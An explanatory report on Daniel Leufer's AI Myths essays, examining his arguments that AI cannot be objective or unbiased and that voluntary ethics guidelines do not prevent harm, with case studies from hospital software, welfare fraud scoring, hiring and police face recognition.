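# Daniel Leufer on AI objectivity, bias and the limits of AI ethics guidelines

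## Who is Daniel Leufer, and what is AI Myths?

Daniel Leufer is a philosopher by training who works on technology policy in Brussels for Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for human rights in the digital world. In July 2020 he launched AI Myths, a website of essays on eight common misconceptions about artificial intelligence. One essay is about the belief that AI systems can be objective or free of bias, and another is about the belief that published codes of ethics will keep those systems from doing harm. Leufer rejected both beliefs. In much of his later work, he argues for binding law based on human rights.

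Leufer has a doctorate from KU Leuven in Belgium. An earlier biography, RightsCon's *Daniel Leufer*, lists his research subjects as political philosophy (especially political dissidence), the philosophy of technology, and the philosophy and sociology of war. He came to AI policy through a Mozilla Open Web Fellowship, a joint scheme of Mozilla and the Ford Foundation. Access Now hosted him for the whole fellowship, from October 2019 to July 2020. He then joined its staff as Europe Policy Analyst, focusing on facial recognition and other biometric technologies, which identify or classify people by their bodies.

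By December 2026, his Access Now staff profile, *Daniel Leufer*, listed him as Senior Policy Analyst and Emerging Technologies Policy Lead, and as a member of the Expert Group on AI Futures at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The work it listed for 2026 ranges well beyond bias and ethics codes: a series of posts on the security weaknesses of large language models, an open letter against deleting a transparency rule from the EU's AI Act, and a joint statement in June calling for militaries to stop using AI in decisions that lead to a strike.

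### How the site came about

The idea for AI Myths dates from RightsCon 2019, Access Now's digital rights conference, in Tunis. Leufer took part in a working session there with people from civil society, governments, international institutions and companies, who had met to find ways to coordinate their work on AI and human rights. In *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*, an August 2020 post for Access Now, he recalled that they shared a more mundane problem, the time they all spent correcting the same errors. People kept using "artificial intelligence" without saying what they meant, and kept insisting that any regulation would kill innovation. The group drew up a first list of harmful misconceptions, which became Leufer's project for the Mozilla fellowship he was applying for at the time.

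After receiving the fellowship, he published a call for submissions, Mozilla Foundation's *Dismantling AI myths and hype*, with a survey attached. AI systems can be opaque for technical reasons, because nobody can easily trace how a large neural network reaches its output, and for legal ones, because companies guard their systems as trade secrets. In the call, Leufer explained the project's rationale by adding that hype also makes AI opaque. A government that announces it is "optimising social services" with AI may be dismissing case workers and buying decision software that nobody outside the vendor can inspect, and the announcement makes these changes hard to question. He invited readers to say which myths were doing the most harm, suggest others, and name people already working against them.

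The survey results and further consultation produced the final eight myths. Three are about what AI is: that the term has a clear meaning, that AI has agency of its own, and that it looks like a shiny humanoid robot. Two are about its powers: that AI can solve any problem and that superintelligence is coming soon. The other three are that AI can be objective or unbiased, that ethics guidelines will save us, and that we can't regulate AI. The site went live on 29 July 2020, during that year's online RightsCon, according to the launch notice in AI Myths' *News*.

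Leufer gave two accounts of how the ethics guidelines myth became one of the eight. In the August 2020 post, he wrote that "AI ethics washing", talking about ethics to look responsible while putting off regulation, was one of the issues with the most votes in the survey. In an opinion piece about the site for the journal *Patterns*, he attributed the choice to editorial discretion. These accounts can both be true, because respondents voted on a complaint about corporate behaviour, and someone then had to decide to frame the essay around the wider belief that guidelines are enough to govern AI. The votes are weak evidence of what the public believes, since the people who answered a call for AI myths were already annoyed by them.

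### What kind of text it is, and who wrote it

Leufer wrote the site for people who have to argue about AI without being specialists. He thought first of civil society organisations, since groups that work on welfare or hate speech increasingly encounter AI systems in their work. The launch announcement, Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths*, adds policymakers, activists and consumers to the audience. Each essay sets out a misconception, works through the objections to it and ends with a long reading list. Some include interactive tools. One rewrites news headlines to put the people behind a system back in the sentence, and another replaces the word "AI" with plainer terms such as "computer program".

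The essays on objectivity and ethics guidelines report no experiments or surveys of Leufer's own. They gather and connect research by computer scientists, lawyers and journalists, so the strength of a given point usually depends on the study behind it. *The project*, the AI Myths page about the site itself, explains that none of the eight myths has a simple refutation, and that the essays clear away the obvious errors before introducing more complicated views. The essays are therefore less blunt than their titles, which might lead a reader to expect a proof that unbiased AI is impossible.

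Leufer did not write all of AI Myths himself. Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller wrote the two main parts of the essay on regulation, *We can't regulate AI*. Jang's part asks whether governments understand AI well enough to regulate it, and Mueller's asks whether regulation kills innovation. Both were students in Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic in the first half of 2020, and Leufer edited their drafts. The essays on objectivity and on ethics guidelines have no such credit. Leufer thanks reviewers for their comments on the site and takes responsibility for any remaining faults, so it is fair to treat the arguments of those two essays as his.

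He also thanks Fanny Hidvégi, then Access Now's Europe Policy Manager, for guiding the project from start to finish. They later wrote *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (Leufer and Hidvégi, 2024), which criticises the design of the AI Act and appeared in the online companion to the *UCLA Law Review*. Many of his other later texts are also joint work, or statements that dozens of organisations signed, so they show a movement's position at least as much as his own.

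### One argument across three essays

The essays on objectivity, ethics guidelines and regulation form a single argument. Bias in an AI system comes partly from faulty data or careless code, but also from the society that produced the data and the institution that uses the result, so a technical repair can't remove all of it. Voluntary principles don't solve the rest of the problem, because each company decides what they mean and whether it has followed them. Some of the remedy therefore has to come from outside the company, and Leufer's answer is law. Someone could agree that an outside remedy is needed and still think that legislators would do no better. The essay on regulation partly answers this objection by arguing that governments can regulate AI and that doing so need not stop useful innovation.

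To follow the argument in detail, a reader needs to know some basics about how these systems work and how a principle differs from a law.

### Machine learning

Nearly everything called AI today is machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. In AI Myths' *AI can be objective/unbiased*, Leufer explained the difference with the example of a bank loan.

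Suppose a bank wants software to sort loan applications. A programmer can write the rules directly, such as rejecting anyone below a certain income. These rules can be grossly unfair. Leufer's example is a line of code that rejects every applicant who enters "female" as their sex. But a person who reads the code will find that line and can delete it.

With machine learning, the programmer doesn't write such a line. The bank collects its records of past borrowers, which show what it knew about each of them when they applied and whether they repaid. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings so that its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. For each new applicant, the system typically returns a score estimating how much they resemble the borrowers who repaid. The bank chooses a cut-off and lends to those above it.

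If the bank spent decades denying minorities credit, its records contain that history, and the system is likely to learn it. The result can still look objective, because nobody in this process has to dislike any group of people, and nobody has written down a reason for refusing anyone. Skewed records are only one of several ways bias can enter the system.

Leufer thought that the word "AI" makes such problems harder to see. The main example in AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* is Predictim, a company that offered to screen babysitters. It claimed that its advanced artificial intelligence could read a candidate's social media posts and produce risk scores for traits such as drug abuse, bullying and "attitude". In plainer terms, the company ran people's posts through language software that could not recognise irony or understand context. Similar tools had a record of wrongly flagging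 what African Americans wrote. Predictim folded after a public backlash. Leufer advises replacing "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning" wherever it appears. If the sentence stops making sense, it probably made little sense before.

Parts of that essay are out of date. In 2020 Leufer could describe machine learning systems as so fragile that a slight change of task might mean retraining them from scratch, but today's general-purpose language models take on new tasks from a written instruction. A more capable model would still have had Predictim's problem, because "attitude" is not a clear-cut category that software could detect.

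### Principles, laws and rights

Ethics guidelines are published principles for AI that an organisation adopts voluntarily. A company may announce that its systems will be fair, transparent and respectful of privacy. If it breaks that promise, it may get bad press, but the guidelines carry no legal penalty. The company also decides what "fair" means, and as Leufer pointed out in AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us*, researchers have shown that some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. Two companies can therefore both commit to fairness and build systems based on conflicting definitions of it. This practice of companies setting, interpreting and enforcing their own rules is called self-regulation.

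A binding law differs on each of these points. A legislature defines the duty, the law applies to firms that never volunteered, and a regulator or court settles what the words mean when a company and a citizen disagree. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, already covers many AI systems. Under it, data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

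In her half of the regulation essay, Jang gave an economic reason for preferring law that does not assume companies are acting in bad faith. Testing a system properly costs money. A firm that pays for it voluntarily can lose customers to a cheaper rival that does not, and in time every firm comes under pressure to skimp on testing. A legal minimum that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. Jang answered the objection that politicians don't understand the technology by saying that they seldom need to. In 1887 the United States Congress required railway fares to be "reasonable and just" without needing to know how steam engines work. Her reply works best where the harm is visible from outside, as an excessive fare is. A loan applicant whom a scoring system has wrongly turned down may never find out, so a law for that case has to cover records, testing and access to the system.

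Leufer wanted laws that take human rights as their starting point. Human rights law consists of treaties and constitutional texts that oblige states to respect certain interests of every person, such as privacy, free assembly and freedom from discrimination. The main texts in Europe are the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows individuals to bring a case against a state before a court in Strasbourg. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Governments may limit most of the others, but only through law, for a legitimate purpose, and no further than that purpose requires.

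These duties fall on states first and reach private companies mostly through ordinary legislation. Mueller's half of *We can't regulate AI* lists the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights among the obligations that companies already have. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not a treaty and create no legal duty by themselves. Access Now and Amnesty International led the drafting of the 2018 Toronto Declaration on equality and machine learning, which is also voluntary. It is a civil society text about duties that exist elsewhere in law.

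### How the EU makes a law

Most of the legal developments in this report take place in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose most legislation. It often first publishes a white paper, which sets out its ideas and invites comment. Its formal proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Both can amend the proposal, and it becomes law only when they approve the same version. They usually reach agreement in closed negotiations with the Commission, known as trilogues. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, often in stages over several years, and the Commission can later propose changes to it through the same procedure.

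Campaigners can press their case at every one of these stages. Wording matters from the beginning: members of a Dutch alliance on AI objected that the Commission's 2020 white paper defined AI so loosely that the definition covered any piece of software ever written, which is an awkward basis for deciding whom a law binds. The main dates are these:

- 2018: The Commission appoints the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers that includes Hidvégi.
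- 2019: The group publishes its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which are voluntary.
- 2020: The Commission issues its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence and consults on a future law.
- 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 2024: Parliament and Council adopt the AI Act, which enters into force in August.

AI Myths appeared about five months after the white paper, when the Commission had suggested a law but not yet drafted one. Access Now answered the consultation with six recommendations, including a ban on uses of AI incompatible with fundamental rights. The law review article by Leufer and Hidvégi is dated 21 May 2024, the day the Council gave the AI Act its final approval.

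## Why does Leufer say that AI cannot be objective or unbiased?

Leufer argues in AI Myths that bias enters machine learning systems by several routes, that removing it forces a choice between rival definitions of fairness, and that a system which passed every fairness test could still harm people. He is responding to sellers and buyers of AI systems, who often claim that the systems make decisions more accurate and more objective. The claim sounds plausible because human judgement is prone to unconscious prejudice. Leufer's first point depends on case studies and his second on a mathematical result. His third is mostly a judgement about who should have power over whom, which better statistics would not settle.

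### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, "bias" has a technical meaning unrelated to prejudice. Leufer took his account of bias from David Danks and Alex John London, who define it as any deviation from a standard. An estimate is statistically biased if it differs systematically from the true value for a population, and a judgement is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm. Statistical bias can be useful. If a bank knows that its records contain too few reliable borrowers from one district, it can give those borrowers extra weight in training. This deliberate deviation from the records may lead the model to treat people better.

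Showing that AI systems have biases in this statistical sense would be easy and not very interesting. Leufer was concerned with AI bias in the everyday sense, a tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others. Whether a given system has that tendency is a question of fact, so his case depends on examples.

### How bias gets in

Leufer lists three ways bias can enter an AI system, which he borrowed from the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton. The most obvious is through biased data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 8 million web documents, collected from links that Reddit users had posted and at least a few others had voted up. Timnit Gebru and Eun Seo Jo pointed out that Reddit's users were mostly young urban men, so the collection reflected what those men liked to discuss. When researchers gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences about different kinds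 of people, it often completed them with racist and sexist text.

Amazon's recruiting tool is a better-known case, but Leufer overstated it when he wrote that the system "automatically rejected CVs from women applicants". According to the original Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the tool gave applicants between one and five stars. Amazon had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down any CV containing the word "women's" as well as graduates of two women's colleges. Dastin's anonymous sources said that recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

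The accurate version supports Leufer's argument better than his own does. Amazon's engineers edited the programs to ignore those terms, but they could not be sure that the models wouldn't screen out women in other ways. The models already favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's CVs. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and Amazon gave up on it.

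Bias can also come from what the data leave out. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs of their faces. All of them did best on men and on lighter-skinned people, and worst on darker-skinned women. One face dataset they discussed was an estimated 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent White. Leufer's other example comes from Virginia Eubanks, who studied a model that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used to predict child abuse and neglect. Its data covered only families who had used public services, so in effect it treated children as safe if their families could pay for private help. The county could collect data on everyone, but Leufer thought it should first ask whether such a model belongs in child protection at all.

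The third route is the proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a system is meant to predict. A video site is meant to recommend good videos but can't measure quality, so it predicts clicks, and sensational videos get many clicks. Proxies matter to a 2020 dispute that Leufer recounted. After an image tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a White man, the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. Gebru objected that fairness is not only about datasets. A hospital case supports her, because the system was biased even though its data were accurate.

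### The hospital algorithm

American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

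Race was not among the software's inputs, but Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8.

The cause was the software's use of cost as a proxy for illness. The manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to likely reasons, including poverty, poor transport, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because the software predicted costs well for both groups, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

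To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without the bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Leufer reported 46.5 per cent as what the share should have been. That is a fair measure of the bias but not a forecast of what better software would do, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available when a prediction is made. When the researchers trained a new model to predict chronic conditions, its highest-risk group was 26.7 per cent Black, compared with 14.1 per cent for a model that predicted total costs.

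### Why fairness criteria conflict

The hospital software treated the two groups equally when judged by costs but unequally when judged by health. Health was clearly the more important test, since the programme existed to help sick people. In other cases the choice is often unclear, because both tests measure something worth having.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed a dispute of this kind about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by an equation:

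FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the bank in the loan example, which refuses people whom its model expects to default, the symbols mean the following:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who really would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of future defaulters whom the model misses.
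- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the bank wrongly refuses.

The equation comes from counting people. The model correctly refuses a fraction (1 − FNR) of the defaulters. For each correct refusal, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong refusals by the number of good payers gives the FPR.

Suppose the model flags 70 per cent of future defaulters in each of two groups, and 70 per cent of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. By both measures, it treats the groups equally.

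| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters correctly refused | 350 | 140 |
| All refusals | 500 | 200 |
| Good payers wrongly refused | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused a loan as one in group B. The bank could make these rates equal by refusing another 180 people in B who would have repaid, but then only 37 per cent of its refusals in B would be correct. It could instead refuse fewer people in A, but to lower the rate for reliable borrowers there to 7.5 per cent while keeping its refusals equally reliable, it would have to lend to more than four in five of A's defaulters. The conflict disappears only if both groups default at the same rate or if prediction is perfect, meaning that the model never refuses anyone who would have repaid.

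In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended within two years, so some conflict was unavoidable. The equation doesn't show why the rates differ. Crime records partly reflect who the police watch, as Obermeyer and colleagues noted, so even p may be a biased measurement.

Leufer thought people should look beyond adjusting algorithms and ask whether they could tackle the underlying injustice by other means. He did not conclude from such results that fairness is hopeless. The mathematics supports only the narrower conclusion that no system is neutral about which errors matter. Whoever builds or buys one decides, knowingly or not, how to divide the mistakes. But the equation applies to any yes-or-no decision, including a human loan officer's, so it gives no reason to prefer the loan officer to an algorithm.

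### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

The best objection to Leufer's position comes from Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote the hospital study. In a *New York Times* article that Leufer discussed at length, Mullainathan conceded that algorithms can be biased but argued that they are still easier to fix than people. Researchers have to set up a real-world experiment to find out whether an employer discriminates, but they can test an algorithm by feeding it two cases that differ only in race and comparing the results.

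The hospital study itself supports him. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients. Together they kept the software and changed only what it predicted, from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The hospital's doctors, who could overrule the score, had corrected only a little of the bias, and nobody knows of a comparable adjustment for doctors.

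Leufer first replied by citing the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who argued that such repairs are easy only in theory, because hardly any outside researchers can access the systems. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise described their own access to the software's inputs, outputs and target as unusual. Leufer added that companies can refuse inspection by citing trade secrets, so the public has to rely on their goodwill. The two sides are closer on this point than they look, because Mullainathan and his co-authors had called in an earlier article for regulation that would open algorithms to audit.

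Mullainathan and Leufer differ more over what should happen after an audit. Mullainathan expected the system to be repaired, while Leufer thought that some systems might be beyond repair, and that in some settings nobody should use even a system that performs well.

### Harm without bias

That view led Leufer to question the whole practice of describing AI's harms as bias. He drew on Julia Powles, who considered a face recognition system that works badly on women of colour. Its developers can add more such women to the training data, but the result is a better instrument of surveillance. A racist police force could do more damage with a system that recognises everyone equally well. (Leufer's later campaign for bans on biometric surveillance follows the same reasoning.)

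Kinjal Dave criticized the word "bias" itself. It comes from a psychological theory about individual perception, so Dave argued that it directs attention to engineers' intentions and away from the power of the institutions they work for. Dave asked why people don't speak of algorithmic racism or sexism instead. Rebekah Overdorf and colleagues wrote about people whom fairness tests don't count. A navigation app can serve all its users equally well while sending heavy traffic down a quiet street whose residents never installed it. They also noted that making an algorithm for granting subprime loans fairer might only mean that more people get a bad loan.

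These examples show that fairness between groups is not enough to make a system acceptable, but they don't show that removing bias is pointless. When a system distributes something good, as the hospital software did, a fairer version helps more of the people who need it. The objection is strongest against systems that exist to watch or punish people.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing such a system, called Smart Check, in 2019 and tried hard to make it fair. Smart Check scored welfare applications and flagged those an investigator should examine, who could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model's 15 inputs, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on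 a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

Whether the first version of the model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model wrongly flagged 44 per cent of non-Dutch people and 26 per cent of Dutch people. But of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 40 per cent were flagged wrongly, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it looked at wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 per cent worse.

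The engineers then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases in its training data. The gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, but other gaps grew, including one between parents and people without children. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

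In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying which applications needed investigating. The city stopped the project that November, having spent roughly €500,000.

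Amsterdam's experience is good evidence that a fix for bias can work in testing and fail in use, but weaker evidence that nobody could build a fair model. The pilot lasted only a few months, and the city had probably set the cut-off for flagging too low, though this would not explain why the bias changed direction. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year. Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on totals the city calculated, because privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records.

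The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. When it cancelled Smart Check, it went back to using caseworkers. Leufer's broader objection still applies despite this comparison, because it was not only about error rates. In 2022, a council representing welfare recipients had told the city to drop the experiment because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and it considered an algorithm a disproportionate response.

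### Language models in hiring

The clearest evidence against the idea that AI is always more biased than people comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The researchers gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented job applicants. The two applicants in each pair had the same qualifications and work history, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one. The researchers asked the models whether to invite each applicant to a telephone interview.

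OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. An earlier experiment with real employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Most of the models from 2024 or later favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and the few others showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar, with most of the newer models favouring women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

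Some models were less biased than human recruiters on this test. But the test only measures whether a name changes a one-word answer to one fixed prompt, and an employer's own instructions could produce different results. Gao and colleagues suggested that developers' later training had first overcorrected the bias and then reduced it, but they did not test that explanation. If they are right, bias in these models results partly from developers' choices. That would fit both Leufer's view that the training data are only part of the problem and Mullainathan's view that developers can change the result.

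### Face recognition in British policing

Error rates in face recognition still differ greatly between some groups, depending on the software and its settings. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the program British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. At one of the lower settings, it produced false matches for 0.04 per cent of White people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. *Gender Shades*, which measured a different task, had also found the worst results for darker-skinned women.

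The program was old, and its maker told Biometric Update that newer versions had much less bias, according to *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Large disparities are not inevitable, since other software performs better. When the laboratory tested a system for scanning live video, it found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three settings it examined, as Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports.

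The police's handling of the older program supports Leufer more than the error rates do. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully pressed to keep using a system they knew to be biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Their choice harmed the people whom the system wrongly matched. O'Neil had worried about outside researchers' access, but in this case even Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias. It complained about this in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), since it had met regularly with the Home Office and police bodies.

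The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias. But in November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm in use for searching stored photographs was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence. Better software would reduce false matches but wouldn't correct that misunderstanding.

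### "Objective" AI as a condition of sale

Governments have begun to demand the objectivity that Leufer called a myth. In July 2025 the United States told AI companies that the systems they sell to the federal government must be "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". President Trump's executive order on "preventing woke AI in the federal government" named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a biased ideology. In *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, Humphreys (2025) saw a contradiction in demanding unbiased AI while dictating how it should treat a contested political subject.

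The order concerns political slant rather than worse treatment of groups of people, but Danks and London's definition of bias as deviation from a standard covers both. Here, the government chose the standard. Humphreys went further and claimed that correcting one bias necessarily replaces it with another. The hiring experiment counts against that, since at least one model showed no significant preference by race or gender. But Gao and colleagues could say so only because they had first specified what they were measuring. A supplier who promises the government "objective" AI has to do the same, and people can dispute the choice of what to measure on political grounds.

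## Why does Leufer say that ethics guidelines will not prevent harm?

Leufer thinks guidelines fail to govern AI because the companies that adopt them also interpret them and face no consequences for breaking them. He wrote during a boom in such guidelines. Anna Jobin and colleagues, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), counted 84 documents of ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. By 2020, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch listed more than 160.

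### Why agreement can be a bad sign

The guidelines are very similar. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 sets of principles and found eight recurring themes: privacy, fairness, transparency, safety, accountability, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and promotion of human values.

Leufer thought the list mainly showed how little the principles demand, though an optimist might see an emerging consensus in it. In AI Myths he argued that it is far easier for a company to sign a vague principle than to change how it does business. If a promise of fairness had serious legal consequences, companies would be fighting over the definition of fairness. Machine learning researchers had 21 definitions to choose from, some of them incompatible. A commitment to "human values" rules out even less, since the people behind history's worst atrocities were also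 acting on human values.

Vague wording can't be the whole problem, though, because vague texts can work when a court or regulator eventually interprets them. The American law of 1887 that required "reasonable and just" railway fares was vague, and so are most constitutional rights. The Berkman Klein researchers similarly wrote that principles alone would be at best "gently persuasive", and that their effect would depend on the laws, policies and professional habits around them. Leufer's complaint about wording therefore depends on his complaint about enforcement.

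### Nobody to enforce the promise

Leufer observed that many of the biggest technology companies had signed several sets of guidelines and still regularly released products that caused harm. When someone noticed the harm, the companies promised to do better. Governments likewise endorsed the OECD's principles for AI while installing live face recognition in public places.

Some companies hired ethicists, whom the accounting firm KPMG listed in early 2019 among the five AI specialists that businesses most needed. Leufer doubted that an ethicist could stop a serious abuse, because the harm is sometimes part of what makes the product profitable. His example was Clearview AI's face recognition product, which he thought should not exist. An ethicist who agreed would have to say so in a meeting with the people building it. Outside advisers have the same difficulty if they can't block anything.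 In 2019 Google set up an AI ethics board without a veto, and almost immediately dissolved it after a backlash over its membership.

Leufer's last objection is to how companies reason about harm. Under the first of Google's 2018 AI principles, the company would go ahead where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". Leufer asked who would get the benefits and who would suffer the harm. Google makes that judgment, and the people at risk may have no say in it. Even an honest calculation can favor going ahead at their expense, because small conveniences for millions of users can add up to more than a grave injury to a few. As an alternative, he proposes human rights law, which starts from harms that no benefit can justify.

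Leufer was a little unfair to Google here. The same document listed four kinds of AI that the company would not pursue, including weapons. He did not mention this list, although it was close to the outright prohibitions, or "red lines", that he wanted.

### Ethics washing

These objections would hold even if every company were sincere, but critics who speak of ethics washing think some are not. Rodrigo Ochigame described three options for regulating a technology in an article Leufer called inflammatory. A government can leave everything to voluntary principles, pass moderate rules that require technical adjustments without much effect on profits, or restrict and ban some uses. According to Ochigame, technology companies support voluntary principles and moderate rules but oppose bans, and talk of "ethical AI" helps them defend that position.

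Leufer thought the timing of the boom fitted this account, since enthusiasm and money for AI ethics came at the same time as the fear of regulation. He admitted that the cause was hard to establish. Those years also brought scandals, such as Google's photo app labelling a Black couple as gorillas in 2015, and companies might have published principles in response to them even if no law had been likely.

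More direct evidence comes from the High-Level Expert Group, which wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described the drafting to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define what nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

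Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Developers are instead supposed to weigh "tensions" between principles and document the compromises they make. Metzinger (2019) complained in slides that industry dominated the guidelines and that their concrete recommendations had no real substance.

Metzinger called this ethics washing, and the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use, agreed. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) quoted Metzinger's charge that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". The guidelines did delay the group's other task, recommending laws, which it interrupted in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. But the Commission proposed a binding law two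 years after the guidelines appeared, so anyone who hoped to prevent legislation altogether failed.

Access Now said that business representatives were a majority of the group, but Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 with the lobbying associations, which is exactly half. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from organisations for consumers and civil rights. Pressure for deletions didn't come only from industry. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming conscious or independent, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw.

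The account of the red lines also comes mostly from people who lost the argument. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC said that the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had got the term removed. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger himself called the guidelines lukewarm, "deliberately vague" and a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text on the subject in the world.

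### The milder verdict of April 2019

Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now was also a member of the group. She and Leufer responded to the guidelines in Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, which is less critical than the essay he published the following year. They supported the guidelines' values and objectives. They particularly liked that the group had based its four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which made it easier for legislators to turn the principles into law.

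Hidvégi and Leufer thought voluntary guidelines could "only be a first step". The guidelines said trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, but they discussed ethics at length and left out the law. They also included a list of questions for developers, presented as an occasion for open reflection rather than a checklist. Hidvégi and Leufer thought developers should reflect on ethics only after checking that a system complies with the law and with human rights.

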